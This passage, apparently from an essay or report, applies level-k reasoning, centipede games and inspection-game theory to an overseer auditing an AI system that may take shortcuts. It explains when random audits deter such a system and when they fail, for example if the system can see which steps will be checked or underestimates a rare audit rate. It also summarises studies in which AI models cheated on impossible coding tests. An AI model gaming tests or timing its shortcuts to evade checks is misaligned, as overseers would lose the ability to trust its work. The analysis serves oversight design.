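where s₀ is the anchor and γ is the fraction in the rules, here 2/3. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is 50. The guesses from level 1 to level 10 are then 33.3, 22.2, 14.8, 9.9, 6.6, 4.4, 2.9, 2.0, 1.3 and 0.9, so it takes ten levels to fall below 1.

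Deleting dominated guesses round by round gives a slightly larger number. The average cannot exceed 100, so no guess above 66.7 makes sense. If nobody goes above 66.7, no guess above 44.4 makes sense either, and after k rounds the highest surviving guess is 100 · (2/3)ᵏ. This falls below 1 after twelve rounds, two more than the chain from 50 needs, because deletion allows for level-0 players all naming 100. Neither sequence reaches the equilibrium of 0. If only whole numbers are allowed, the chain from 50 runs 33, 22, 15, 10, 7, 5, 3, 2, 1 and stays at 1 from level 9 on.

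The number of levels depends heavily on γ. If the target were half the average, six levels would bring the guess below 1. If it were nine-tenths, it would take 38. The chain settles because a difference of 3 in the expected average changes the guess by only 2. Mathematicians call such a rule a contraction. Bernheim proves that when the best responses in a two-player game form a contraction, the only rationalizable actions are the equilibrium ones. He also considers agents who check only the first k steps in their chain of beliefs. Their choices come close to rationalizable ones if k is high enough, but he thinks k is unlikely to be high enough in practice to rely on this.

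A player who reasons through enough levels to solve the game may still lose it. If everyone else names 22.2, the target is 14.8, and a level-3 player easily beats a level-10 player. Groups of people do stay well above 0 when they first play, as a later section describes. The cognitive hierarchy model builds this into the agent's beliefs about other players. Camerer and colleagues suggest an average level of 1.5 for people. With that average, the formula Ebrahimi and colleagues use for the model gives guesses of 33.3, 26.7, 23.9 and 22.8 at levels 1 to 4, and never goes below about 22.3, because even the deepest reasoner expects some people to guess at random.

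A chain can also look as though it will settle but fail to. In the number-naming game from the first section, where undercutting the other player by two earns a bonus, the best responses fall to 50 at level 10. But nobody can undercut 50, so a level-11 player does best by naming 70, which earns the highest basic payment, and the descent starts again.

### A cycle of four levels

The original checking game behaves like this from the start. Suppose the level-0 system complies and the level-0 overseer does not check. Above level 0, the system complies only if it expects a check, and the overseer checks only if it expects a shortcut. Working up one level at a time gives these actions.

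| Level | System expects | System | Overseer expects | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no prediction | complies | no prediction | does not check |
| 1 | no check | takes the shortcut | compliance | does not check |
| 2 | no check | takes the shortcut | a shortcut | checks |
| 3 | a check | complies | a shortcut | checks |
| 4 | a check | complies | compliance | does not check |
| 5 | no check | takes the shortcut | compliance | does not check |

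The actions at level 4 are the same as at level 0. Each level depends only on the one below, so the actions keep repeating every four levels. Deletion removes none of them, because each is a best response to something the other side might do, and by Bernheim's argument, every action in such a cycle is rationalizable.

Reasoning more levels deep doesn't reliably help the overseer, and one who reasons too far can do as badly as one who doesn't reason at all. Suppose the system is at level 2 and takes the shortcut. A level-3 overseer predicts this correctly, checks and gets −1. A level-4 overseer expects a level-3 system, which would comply, so it doesn't check and gets −5. A level-5 overseer also gets −5, but a level-6 overseer checks again. Even a level-2 overseer checks and gets −1, but only because it wrongly assumes the system is at level 1.

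Mistakes about the anchor have the same effect as miscounting levels, so an overseer who knows the system's level exactly but has the wrong anchor may be no better off than one who has the right anchor and miscounts. If the level-0 overseer always checked, the system would comply at levels 0 and 1, take the shortcut at levels 2 and 3, and comply again at level 4, which is the same cycle one level later. All four possible pairs of level-0 actions lie on this cycle.

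Cycles of this kind also appear when people play. In Frey and Goldstone (2012), *Cyclic game dynamics driven by iterated reasoning*, groups played a game that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. The groups' choices cycled, although economists had argued that reasoning about each other's reasoning would help players settle into equilibrium.

The reversals in the checking game also depend on each side being certain of the other's level. If both sides keep the same anchors but have cognitive hierarchy beliefs with an average level of 1.5, a level-2 overseer puts 60% on a shortcut and checks. Overseers at every higher level also check, because they put at least 58% on a shortcut, well above the 20% threshold. The system takes the shortcut at levels 1 and 2 and complies from level 3 upwards. With an average level of 0.55, in the middle of the range that Wright and Leyton-Brown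 estimate, the system takes the shortcut at every level above 0, because it never expects more than about an 11% chance of a check. The overseer still checks from level 2 upwards. Under either average, two levels are enough for the overseer, provided it spreads its belief over several levels of system.

### Random play, and checking every time

The checking game has no equilibrium in which both sides choose a fixed action, because one side would always do better by switching. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize, which each is willing to do only if its two actions have the same expected payoff. This happens at the two thresholds from the first section, so the system takes the shortcut 20% of the time and the overseer checks 25% of the time.

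Over 100 steps, the overseer makes 25 checks and loses 25 from them. The 75 unchecked steps contain 15 shortcuts on average, from which it loses another 75. Its total loss is 100, an average payoff of −1 per step. The system gets 0 on average, the same as if it complied every time.

Nothing in a single encounter pushes the two sides towards these rates. If the system takes shortcuts 20% of the time, the overseer gets −1 from every possible check rate, so it loses nothing by moving away from 25%. Bernheim objects more broadly that agents who choose once, without seeing each other's choices, have no process that could bring them to an equilibrium. In one of his examples, the only equilibrium gives each player 3, but they average 3.5 if both avoid it and try to outguess each other, with equal success, among the remaining sensible actions. Training adjusts behaviour gradually, but it may not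 supply the missing process either. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, in which an AI solver and its auditor learn together, concludes that the mixed equilibrium is in general not a stable point towards which they move.

An overseer that checks every time also gets −1, whatever the system does, and it needs no anchor, level or estimate of p. Game theorists call this a maximin strategy, one that makes the worst possible result as good as it can be. A policy based on prediction is worth the effort only if it does better than −1, which requires shortcuts to make up less than 20% of the steps it leaves unchecked.

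### Replacing depth with commitment

The overseer can do much better than −1 if it commits in advance to a checking rate. Suppose a random draw decides whether to check each step, with a probability of 26%, and the overseer can't override it. The system knows the rate. A shortcut now has an expected payoff of 1 − 4 × 0.26, or −0.04, so the system complies. The overseer loses only from the checks, so its average payoff is −0.26, which approaches −0.25 as the rate falls towards 25%.

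The overseer checks at almost the same rate as in the mixed equilibrium but loses only about a quarter as much. The difference comes entirely from the system, which takes shortcuts 20% of the time in the equilibrium and never does here. This requires only two levels of prediction. A system that responds to a known rate is at level 1, and an overseer who sets the rate with that response in mind is at level 2. The chain ends there because the overseer can no longer react to what it expects the system to do, so even a system capable of ten levels has nothing more to work out.

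This idea comes from the study of inspection games, which began with the analysis of arms control in the 1960s (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection Games*, 1995). *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) traces the work back to a 1962 memorandum by Melvin Dresher, in which an inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period and the other party can count them. In 1966, Michael Maschler let the inspector announce a random schedule and commit to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after a model in which one firm fixes its output before its competitor does, but in inspection games it is usually called inspector leadership. The inspector is the natural leader because a party with legal obligations cannot openly declare that it will violate them (von Stengel, 2014).

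Von Stengel's formulas cover any game with this circular pattern of preferences. The critical inspection rate is the gain from an unnoticed violation divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a caught one. In the checking game, this is 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%. At this rate the leader gets 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 0 = −0.25. Without commitment, the leader gets −1 by the same formulas.

The leadership model also fits ordinary experience better. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of a book on verification, reports that in practice inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. The mixed equilibrium predicts regular violations, which in the checking game would occur in one step out of five. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study inspections that can produce false alarms and also find that announcing the procedure beforehand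 leads to legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions.

Commitment also makes larger games easier to solve. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) describes a method that finds, for each possible response of the follower, the leader's best commitment that makes that response optimal for the follower, and then picks the best of these commitments for the leader. In the checking game, inducing compliance requires a checking rate of at least 25% and gives the overseer at most −0.25. Inducing the shortcut requires a rate of 25% or less and gives at most −4, so the overseer should induce compliance. A computer can run this method quickly even when both sides have many actions, whereas no fast method is known for finding an equilibrium in two-player games generally.

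At exactly 25% the system is indifferent, and the overseer gets −0.25 or −4 depending on how the system breaks the tie. Conitzer and von Stengel assume that ties go the leader's way, because the leader could otherwise raise the rate by a tiny amount. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) makes the pessimistic assumption about how agents break ties, which is safer when designing oversight. It leaves open how to extend its guarantees to checks that make mistakes. In the checking game, the probability that the overseer checks *and* notices a shortcut must exceed 25%. This assumes that a missed shortcut has the same payoffs as an unchecked one, apart from the overseer's wasted effort. If checks catch half of all shortcuts, the overseer has to check more than half the steps. If they catch fewer than a quarter, even checking every step won't deter the system.

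### Fewer checks and heavier penalties

An overseer that can commit to a check rate benefits from a heavier penalty. Without commitment, a heavier penalty only reduces checking in the mixed equilibrium, as explained in the first section. If the system's loss from a caught shortcut rises from 3 to 9, the check rate falls to 10%, and the overseer still gets −1. With commitment, a rate just above 10% is enough for full compliance, and the overseer gets about −0.1. A penalty of 99 would lower the necessary rate to 1%.

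This suggests checking almost never and punishing very heavily. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds a similar result for a client who pays an AI agent for work and commits to inspecting a fixed share of it at random. For example, an organisation might inspect 10% of the code modules that have passed an initial evaluation. Under certain conditions no best contract exists, because the client can always lower its expected payment by inspecting less and paying more for inspected outcomes. In the limit, these contracts exceed any realistic budget and deter any agent that is even slightly risk-averse.

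*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It trained language models under random audits, keeping the audit rate times the penalty equal to 1. The penalty was 50 at an audit rate of 2%, 20 at 5%, and 5 at 20%. In the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, where offenders weigh the gain against the chance and severity of punishment, all three should deter equally, but frequent audits worked better. For each tenfold increase in the audit rate, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 3.9 percentage points more often (interval 1.6 to 6.5). The effect is modest, but a likely explanation applies widely. A model that isn't told the audit rate has to learn from the penalties it receives, and it receives few when audits are rare.

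### What the system has to believe

The argument for commitment assumes that the system knows how often the overseer checks but cannot see in advance which steps it will check. Conitzer distinguishes committing to a random mixture from choosing an action at random and then committing to it, because in the second case the follower sees the outcome before it moves. If the system could see in advance which steps the overseer would check, it would comply at those 26% of steps and take the shortcut at the other 74%. The overseer's payoff would then be −3.96, nearly as bad as if it never checked.

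The rate is also hard to know if the system can only infer it from experience. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) study a follower who sees a limited number of the leader's random choices and responds to their observed frequency. They prove that in most games where the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, even a tiny amount of this uncertainty makes the ideal mixed commitment lose its value. They address this by moving the commitment some way inside the region where the follower responds as the leader wants.

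Suppose the system in the checking game has seen whether the overseer checked each of ten earlier steps, and takes the observed share as the rate. If the true rate is 26%, there is about a 50% chance that it has seen two checks or fewer, in which case it underestimates the rate and takes the shortcut. The overseer's average payoff at that rate is −2.09, which is worse than checking every time. The best fixed rate is about 55%, which gives −0.61. With a hundred observed steps, the best rate is about 37%, which gives roughly −0.4. Committing to the best rate still gives more than −1 in both cases, but a rate "just above 25%" is right only for a system that knows the rate precisely.

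An overseer might tell the system about the checks. *Truthgate* (2026) tried this with Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, on 60 coding tasks designed to be impossible to complete honestly. Adding "A person will review your work and the test results afterwards" to the prompt significantly reduced cheating, as did "This session is recorded." The notices hardly affected honest work, since the model passed 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks with each notice, compared with 29 without one. But a plain instruction not to special-case the tests, which mentions no check, reduced cheating at least as much as an earlier notice about monitoring. The results therefore don't show that the model estimated its chance of being caught, which is the step the commitment argument relies on.

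A notice can also change behaviour in an unintended way. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), researchers told AI agents that a human auditor reviewed their shared chat. The agents then posted about their own tasks twice as often. Most of the posts reported a contradictory test, and several addressed "the team lead". The study suggests that the agents treated the auditor as an audience rather than a threat. Cheating on the tasks fell slightly, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. In terms of the checking game, the agents may have believed that someone was watching but attached a different payoff to being watched.

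Some systems don't respond to the checking rate. The level-0 system from the previous section takes a shortcut at 10% of steps out of habit, and checking 26% of its steps leaves the overseer worse off (−0.63) than never checking (−0.5). If the system shares the overseer's goals, a case treated later, the payoffs that make deterrence necessary no longer apply.

### The temptation to stop checking

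Once the system complies, each check lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 and finds nothing. If the overseer could secretly stop checking, its payoff would rise from −0.26 to 0. Von Stengel notes that an inspector without the power to commit would stop inspecting in response to legal behaviour. A system that predicts this will take the shortcut, an overseer that predicts the shortcut will check, and both sides are back in the four-level cycle. Conitzer therefore distinguishes commitment from a statement of intent, since an announcement can't influence an opponent who sees that the player would gain by going back on it.

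The same problem arises when the overseer is itself a trained model. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* finds that compliance without audits is not an equilibrium if the solver gains anything from misbehaving, and that compliance under constant audits is an equilibrium only if the auditor loses nothing by auditing a compliant solver. The altered checking game at the start of this section meets that condition because each check brings the overseer +0.5, so rewarding an auditor for every check can replace a binding promise. The paper instead uses a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards of both models, which relies on training changing their behaviour only gradually. In a small coding pipeline built on the model Qwen2.5-7B, this produced 52% fewer hallucinations than the best alternative method tested.

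In practice, a human overseer can do the equivalent by handing the decision to a device, so that temptation can't affect it. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" that determines each inspection with a probability that others can verify. A program could decide in the same way which of a coding agent's edits to review, with the reviewers' time set aside beforehand. An overseer who interacts with the system repeatedly also has a reputation to protect, which the next two sections discuss.

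When deterrence works, the system takes no shortcuts, so an overseer that publishes only the shortcuts it catches has nothing to report. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) cites earlier models in which this absence of findings weakens deterrence, because those under inspection begin to doubt the monitor. The overseer could avoid this by publishing every check it makes, including those that find nothing.

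## Why looking further ahead differs from predicting more deeply

A system that works through a long task has future steps to protect as well as the present one. Planning for them lengthens its horizon but doesn't necessarily raise its level of prediction. In some games, however, each extra step requires an extra level. This depends on whether the other side is still free to choose at the later steps.

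### Ten steps at a fixed level

Suppose the checking game lasts ten steps. Each step has the same payoffs as before, but the system also gets 1 for every step it reaches, and the task ends as soon as the overseer catches a shortcut. These additions are invented, like the original payoffs. The overseer commits in advance to a check rate for each step. The system knows the rates but not which steps the overseer will check.

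Let m be the number of steps left after the present one. An unnoticed shortcut still gains the system 1. A caught one loses it 3, plus at least 1 for each of the m steps it will now never reach. If the check rate is q, a shortcut therefore changes its expected payoff by at most

(1 − q) − q(3 + m) = 1 − q(4 + m).

This is positive only if q is below 1/(4 + m).

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
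|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps left afterwards | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold check rate | 7.7% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 10% | 11.1% | 12.5% | 14.3% | 16.7% | 20% | 25% |

An overseer who sets every rate just above its threshold makes about 1.35 checks over the whole task, compared with 2.5 at the constant 25% rate that the one-step game requires. The system complies throughout in both cases, and the levels of prediction are the same as in the one-step game, 1 for the system and 2 for the overseer.

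The effect of the horizon is clearest at a constant check rate of 10%. A system with a horizon of one step counts only the present reward, so it values a shortcut at 0.6 and takes one at every step. A system that plans for all ten steps complies for the first five, when it has most to lose, and takes shortcuts from step 6 onwards. A system with a horizon of six steps behaves the same way, but one with a horizon of five takes a shortcut at every step.

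The schedule with fewer checks is therefore risky if the overseer overestimates the horizon. A system that counts only the present reward would take shortcuts at each of the first nine steps until the overseer caught it. The overseer would lose about 28 on average, compared with 2.5 at the constant rate. As a compromise, the overseer could assume a horizon of at least three steps. It would then check just above 16.7% of the time for eight steps, 20% at the ninth and 25% at the tenth, for an average total of about 1.8 checks. That schedule also deters systems with longer horizons, since they have more to lose.

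### Four moves and four levels

In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to end the game. *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games* (Ho and Su, 2010) describes a version with four moves and a pot that starts at $5. On each turn, a player can either take 80% of the pot, leaving 20% for the other player, or pass, which doubles the pot. The argument depends only on these proportions.

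| Move | Player | Pot | A gets if the player takes | B gets if the player takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $5 | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | B | $10 | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | A | $20 | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | B | $40 | $8 | $32 |

If nobody takes, the pot reaches $80, of which A gets $64 and B gets $16.

Backward induction solves such a game from the end. At move 4, B prefers $32 to $16 and takes. At move 3, A therefore chooses between $16 now and $8 later, and takes. For the same reason, B takes $8 at move 2 rather than get $4 later, and A takes $4 at move 1 rather than get $2 later. The game ends at the first move, although both players would get more if they reached move 3.

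The level-k model reaches this result one level at a time. Ho and Su's level-0 player always passes.

| Level | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never takes | never takes |
| 1 | never takes | takes at move 4 |
| 2 | takes at move 3 | takes at move 4 |
| 3 | takes at move 3 | takes at move 2 |
| 4 | takes at move 1 | takes at move 2 |

Even if a level-1 player A looks ahead to the end of the game, it passes at move 1 because it expects B to keep passing. A doesn't take at move 1 until level 4, when it predicts a B who predicts an A who predicts a B who will take at the end. With six moves, A would need level 6. Lin and Palfrey assume instead that level-0 players choose at random, and they prove for a broad class of centipede games that taking one move earlier still requires at least one more level.

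The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. In Ho and Su's example, each player gets 3 in a round where both cooperate and 1 where both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Their level-0 player uses tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. A level-1 player does best to defect only in the last round. Starting one round earlier would earn 5 + 1 over the last two rounds instead of 3 + 5. A level-2 player expects that defection and defects in the last two rounds, and a level-k player defects in the last k. Defecting from the start of a ten-round game therefore takes ten levels. (How language models behave in last rounds is a matter for a later section.)

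In the ten-step checking game, the overseer had fixed its later choices in advance, so the system could take them as given and add up the payoffs. In the centipede game, the player at each later move can respond to what it expects next, so each of those moves adds another prediction to the chain.

### Where people stop

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had students at Caltech and at a community college in Pasadena play for real money. Each student played the same game nine or ten times. According to Ho and Su's tabulated figures, the first player took immediately in only 6% of the four-move games at Caltech and 8% at the college. Most games ended at move 2 or 3. In the six-move version, the first player took immediately in only 2% of games at Caltech and 0% at the college, and games most often ended at move 3 at Caltech and move 4 at the college.

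Behaviour moved towards backward induction with practice, though not far. In the four-move game, the share of pairs stopping at move 1 rose from 0% in the first round to 10% in the last, and the share stopping at move 2 rose from 28% to 48%. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the study with ten rounds per treatment and found that play shifted towards earlier stopping somewhat faster.

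These results could arise because people used too few levels or because their horizon was too short. Lin and Palfrey describe a model by Rampal in which players differ only in how many stages they look ahead, and are unsure how far their opponents look. Such players could also pass early because they don't look far enough ahead to see the end of the game. Changing the opponent while keeping the game the same can separate the two explanations. Ho and Su cite an experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij in which many chess players took immediately against equally skilled chess players. If those players pass against weaker opponents, a short horizon cannot be the reason.

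### The beliefs behind backward induction

To take at move 1 by this reasoning, A must believe that B would take at move 2. B would do so only if B believed that A would take at move 3, which depends on what A believes B would do at move 4. So A must believe that B believes that A believes that B is rational. A hundred-move game would need 99 such nested beliefs. Common knowledge of rationality provides as many as any game requires. Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that it leads to the backward induction outcome whenever players see all earlier moves.

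Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, disputes what this proof establishes. He had argued in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily keep to backward induction after someone had departed from it. Suppose A passes at move 1. Under the theory, a rational A with the right beliefs would never do this, so B now has evidence against the assumption B needs to predict move 3. If B passes at move 2, B gets $32 if A passes again and $4 if A takes, which is better on average than taking $8 if the chance of another pass exceeds one in seven. If A expects B to reason this way, A may gain by passing at move 1. Binmore lists Reny among the many researchers who have since tried to treat the problem formally.

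The disagreement is over how to read the conditional "if play reached this move, the player would choose rationally there." *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) compares Aumann's theorem with a result by Robert Stalnaker that seems to contradict it, and shows that both are correct under different readings of the conditional. In practice, if an unexpected move wouldn't change what the players believe about each other, the backward argument holds at every move. If it might change those beliefs, B's belief about move 3 depends on how B explains the surprise, and rationality alone doesn't determine that explanation.

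Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, largely avoids the conditional. He assumes only common knowledge that players will choose rationally at the moves they actually reach, and still concludes that A takes at move 1. Suppose the latest move that play could reach under this assumption were move 3. A must take there, since otherwise play would go further. But then B knew at move 2 that A would take next, and by passing gave up $8 for $4. This contradicts B's rationality at a move B reached. The same reasoning rules out moves 2 and 4, which leaves only move 1.

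This result is strong when the assumption holds, but it doesn't cover what B should do if A passes anyway. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), a critic of Aumann's original claim accepts that it can be justified if "knowledge" has a suitably different meaning. Binmore's case matters more for an overseer, who has to predict what a system will do next after it has done something unexpected. The theorem doesn't help predict that next step.

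### How a small doubt changes the whole game

In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that rational players can cooperate in a finite game if each suspects the other might be an unusual type, such as someone who always plays tit for tat. A selfish player then has a reason to imitate that type for a while.

In the centipede game, a small doubt about whether the other player is selfish can stop players from taking immediately. Suppose 5% of players always pass and the rest care only about money. At each of the first three moves, a selfish player does better by passing if the chance that the other will pass next exceeds one in seven. In equilibrium, 35% of B players pass at move 2: the 5% who always pass, and another 30% who are selfish and imitate them. An A who sees this pass therefore puts the chance that B will pass again at 5/35, or one in seven, and is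 indifferent between taking and passing at move 3. At move 1, the 35% chance that B will pass is well above one in seven, so A always passes, whereas without the doubt A would certainly take. A doubt below 2% would still have some effect, though some A players would then take at move 1.

McKelvey and Palfrey used a model of this kind to explain their data, in which players become more likely to take as the pile grows. Ho and Su object that no single share of unconditional passers fits both lengths of the game. Any share between 1/49 and 1/7 implies that nobody takes at the first three moves of the six-move game, yet half of the Caltech games ended at one of those moves. They also rule out a simple form of fairness in which all players have the same dislike of unequal payoffs, because all pairs should then either stop at once or pass to the end.

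Reinhard Selten's chain store paradox, from 1978, applies the same problem to threats. A chain store faces a series of possible competitors, one in each town. In Ho and Su's version there are ten, and the store gets 5 for each one that stays out, 2 for each one it shares the market with, and 0 for each one it fights in a price war. Fighting the last competitor would deter nobody, so the store would share. The last competitor can predict this and will enter whatever the store did earlier, so fighting the next-to-last would deter nobody either. By backward induction, all ten enter and the store gets 20, although a reputation for fighting might have earned it up to 50. Building such a reputation can benefit the store if competitors think there is a small chance that it always fights.

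Lin and Palfrey get the same effect when competitors know the store's payoffs but are unsure of its level. In their example, a level-0 store fights or shares at random, while stores at levels 1 and 2 always share. A level-2 competitor initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the store is at level 0, which is low enough that it enters. After seeing one fight, it is certain that the store is at level 0 and stays out. A level-2 store gains nothing from this, because it expects only competitors at levels 0 and 1, who ignore its past behaviour. A level-3 store expects 71% of competitors to be at level 2. Fighting loses it 4 now but raises its payoff from each later level-2 competitor by 6, or about 4.2 on average across all competitors. It therefore fights even if only one competitor remains. The store can profit from a reputation only if it predicts that competitors will learn from its actions,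 which in this example requires level 3.

An overseer who promises to check 26% of steps, but isn't bound by the promise, is in a similar position. At the last step it has no reputation left to protect and would rather skip the check, so a system that reasons backwards will doubt the promise at every earlier step too. If the system thinks the overseer might be bound to its rate, the overseer can gain by acting as though it were. But this reputation is harder to build than the store's, because the store has to fight only when someone enters, while the overseer must keep checking even a system that complies. The system also can't easily detect lapses, since an overseer who kept its promise would still leave ten steps in a row unchecked about 5% of the time.

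### Revising levels between games

Ho and Su's dynamic level-k model explains why people stop reasoning at a particular level and why that level changes with practice. Its players can reason to any depth but stop early because they expect others to, so a player who believes the opponent is at level k plays at level k + 1. Players' first guesses about the opponent's level follow a Poisson distribution, and each guess has a weight β. After every game, a player adds 1 to the count for the level the opponent seems to have used, divides each count by the total to get new beliefs, and chooses the level with the highest expected payoff.

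The model predicts that people depart further from backward induction in longer games, and that repetition gradually removes the departures. The lowest level disappears first. Level-1 players in the centipede game keep passing until they believe the chance that their opponent is at level 0 is less than one in seven. With β = 1, this takes 6 games. Level 2 then lasts until game 48 and, by the same formula, level 3 lasts until game 342. McKelvey and Palfrey's subjects played at most ten games, so the model predicts that they would go through only the beginning of this process.

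For the Caltech students, Ho and Su estimate β at about 0.25, which removes level 1 after two games. The model then predicts that no pair will reach move 4 of the four-move game. The share of pairs reaching it fell from 40% to 19%, a smaller drop than predicted. The model also needs an error rate of 29% to fit these students. For the college students, β is so large that nobody changes level within ten games, and a model with fixed levels fits equally well.

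| Log-likelihood (closer to 0 is better) | Caltech | College |
|---|---|---|
| Levels revised between games | −305.8 | −514.7 |
| Fixed levels | −312.3 | −514.7 |
| Some players always pass | −329.8 | −518.8 |
| Backward induction | −357.1 | −646.5 |

The evidence that people reason to a limited number of levels is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they revise those levels as the model describes. At the college, even the advantage over the reputation model is small. *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* (Ho and Su, 2013) later applies the model to two bargaining experiments and reports that it captures the departures from backward induction there too.

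### Revising levels within a game

An overseer usually has to learn while the task is still under way. In Lin and Palfrey's dynamic cognitive hierarchy model, players update their beliefs after every move and anticipate how the other side will learn. Level-0 players choose at random each time, so each pass halves the weight the other player gives to level 0.

This implies, as equilibrium theory does not, that games should end earlier when people play move by move than when they name a stopping point in advance. The reason is the difference Battigalli pointed out between a level-0 player who randomises at each step and one who randomises among whole plans. In a four-move game, the first passes at both turns a quarter of the time, and the second a third of the time. Higher-level players who play move by move should therefore become confident sooner that they face someone who reasons. Lin and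 Palfrey tested this on data from García-Pola and colleagues, in which 352 people played move by move and 151 chose in advance. They expected an effect in three of four games. All three ended earlier under move-by-move play, two of them significantly, and the fourth showed no significant difference in that direction.

More levels of reasoning don't always bring this model closer to backward induction. With Ho and Su's payoffs and an average level of 1.5, nobody above level 0 takes at move 1 or 2. Even a player B at the highest level expects about $16 from passing at move 2, compared with $8 from taking, because a third of all players are at level 1 and will pass at move 3. The average level would have to exceed roughly 3.2 before any player B above level 0 took at move 2.

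| Where four-move games end | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, Caltech | 6% | 43% | 28% | 14% | 9% |
| Observed, college | 8% | 31% | 42% | 16% | 3% |
| Ho and Su, first two games at Caltech | 15% | 32% | 36% | 17% | 0% |
| Reputation, 5% always pass | 0% | 65% | 30% | 4% | 1% |
| Lin and Palfrey, average level 1.5 | 11% | 10% | 44% | 33% | 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the models using Ho and Su's payoffs, without allowing for errors. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Lin and Palfrey, because their model uses 1.5, a general suggestion for people, while the other two use values estimated from the Caltech data. Still, their model predicts that far too few games end at move 2. Lin and Palfrey tested the difference between two ways of playing, which their model can predict correctly even if it gets the share of games ending at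 each move wrong.

Players learning within a game can also infer too much from one move. In Lin and Palfrey's model, if a player makes a move that no reasoning player would make, everyone is permanently convinced that the player is at level 0, even if the move was a slip. Lin and Palfrey suggest allowing for occasional errors at every level, as the overseer in the earlier worked example did, so that no level is ever ruled out.

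The assumed behavior of a level-0 player even determines whether a move should raise or lower a player's estimate of the opponent's level. Ho and Su's level-0 player always passes, so a pass at move 1 suggests a lower level. They left learning within a game out of their model partly because this inference would make the second player more willing to pass than people generally are. Lin and Palfrey's level-0 player passes only half the time, so the same pass makes level 0 less likely. An overseer that watches a system comply has the same problem. If the overseer assumes that a level-0 system always complies, each compliant step is evidence that the system isn't thinking about checks. If the overseer assumes that a level-0 system takes shortcuts at random, the same step suggests that the system may be complying because it expects a check.

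## What an extra level gains and what it costs in repeated play

When two agents meet many times, each can learn from what the other has done, and a deeper model of the other has many chances to help. This benefit is hard to measure by watching people, because nobody can see how many levels a person is using. In a simulation, the researcher sets each agent's level, has agents of different levels play each other, and adds up their winnings.

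### Contests between agents of known level

The central study of this kind, *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013), used four games. Three are versions of rock-paper-scissors: the ordinary game, one with five actions that each beat one other, and one with five actions that each beat two others. In the fourth, Limited Bidding, both players hold tokens worth 1 to 5 and bid one in each of five rounds. Each token can be used only once, so a high bid now weakens a player later. In all four games, one player's gain is the other's loss and a player who chooses at random breaks even on average, so deeper reasoning can gain an advantage only against an opponent whose choices follow a pattern.

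The simplest agent in the study counts its opponent's past moves. If most were paper, it plays scissors. De Weerd and colleagues call this zero-order theory of mind, which is level 1 in the level-k count. A level-2 agent looks at its own past moves. If most were paper, it expects a level-1 opponent to play scissors, so it plays rock. If a level-3 agent's opponent has mostly played paper, the agent expects that opponent to predict scissors and play rock, so it plays paper.

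No agent knows its opponent's level in advance, so each one makes a prediction at every depth it can manage and gives each depth a confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose a level-2 agent's count gives a 50% chance that its opponent will play rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. The agent would play paper based on the count alone. But it also uses deeper reasoning, in which it has 90% confidence, to predict that the opponent will play paper. It therefore multiplies the original probabilities by 0.1 and adds 90 percentage points to paper, which gives 5% rock, 93% paper and 2% scissors. Scissors is now the agent's best choice, with an expected payoff of 0.88.

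After each round, an agent's confidence in a depth of theory-of-mind reasoning rises if that depth predicted correctly and falls if it didn't. But confidence in a greater depth doesn't rise if a shallower one also predicted correctly. This makes the agents slow to conclude that an opponent is sophisticated.

Agents at levels 2 and 3 clearly outperformed opponents with fewer levels, while level 4 added comparatively little. This pattern held in all four games. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, found a similar pattern in negotiations over trades, where both sides can gain. Level-2 agents made better offers than level-1 agents, and level-3 agents did better still because they considered the competing offers others might make. Returns diminished above level 3.

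### Why the returns fall

One possible reason is that a game has too few actions for a deep prediction to add anything. A level-4 agent has four predictions to compare, counting the one from past frequencies. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has only three actions, so at least two of the four predictions must be the same. De Weerd and colleagues included the five-action games partly to test this kind of limit. Level 4 added little there too, so a shortage of actions can't be the whole explanation.

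Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, paired agents at levels 1 to 5 in every combination and ran each pairing 500 times for 512 rounds. In a hide-and-seek game, the deeper agent won on average in every unequal pairing, but it won by less as the gap in levels grew. A deep agent has to infer both how its opponent learns and how deeply its opponent reasons from the same few observations, and its predictions become less accurate as the number of possibilities grows.

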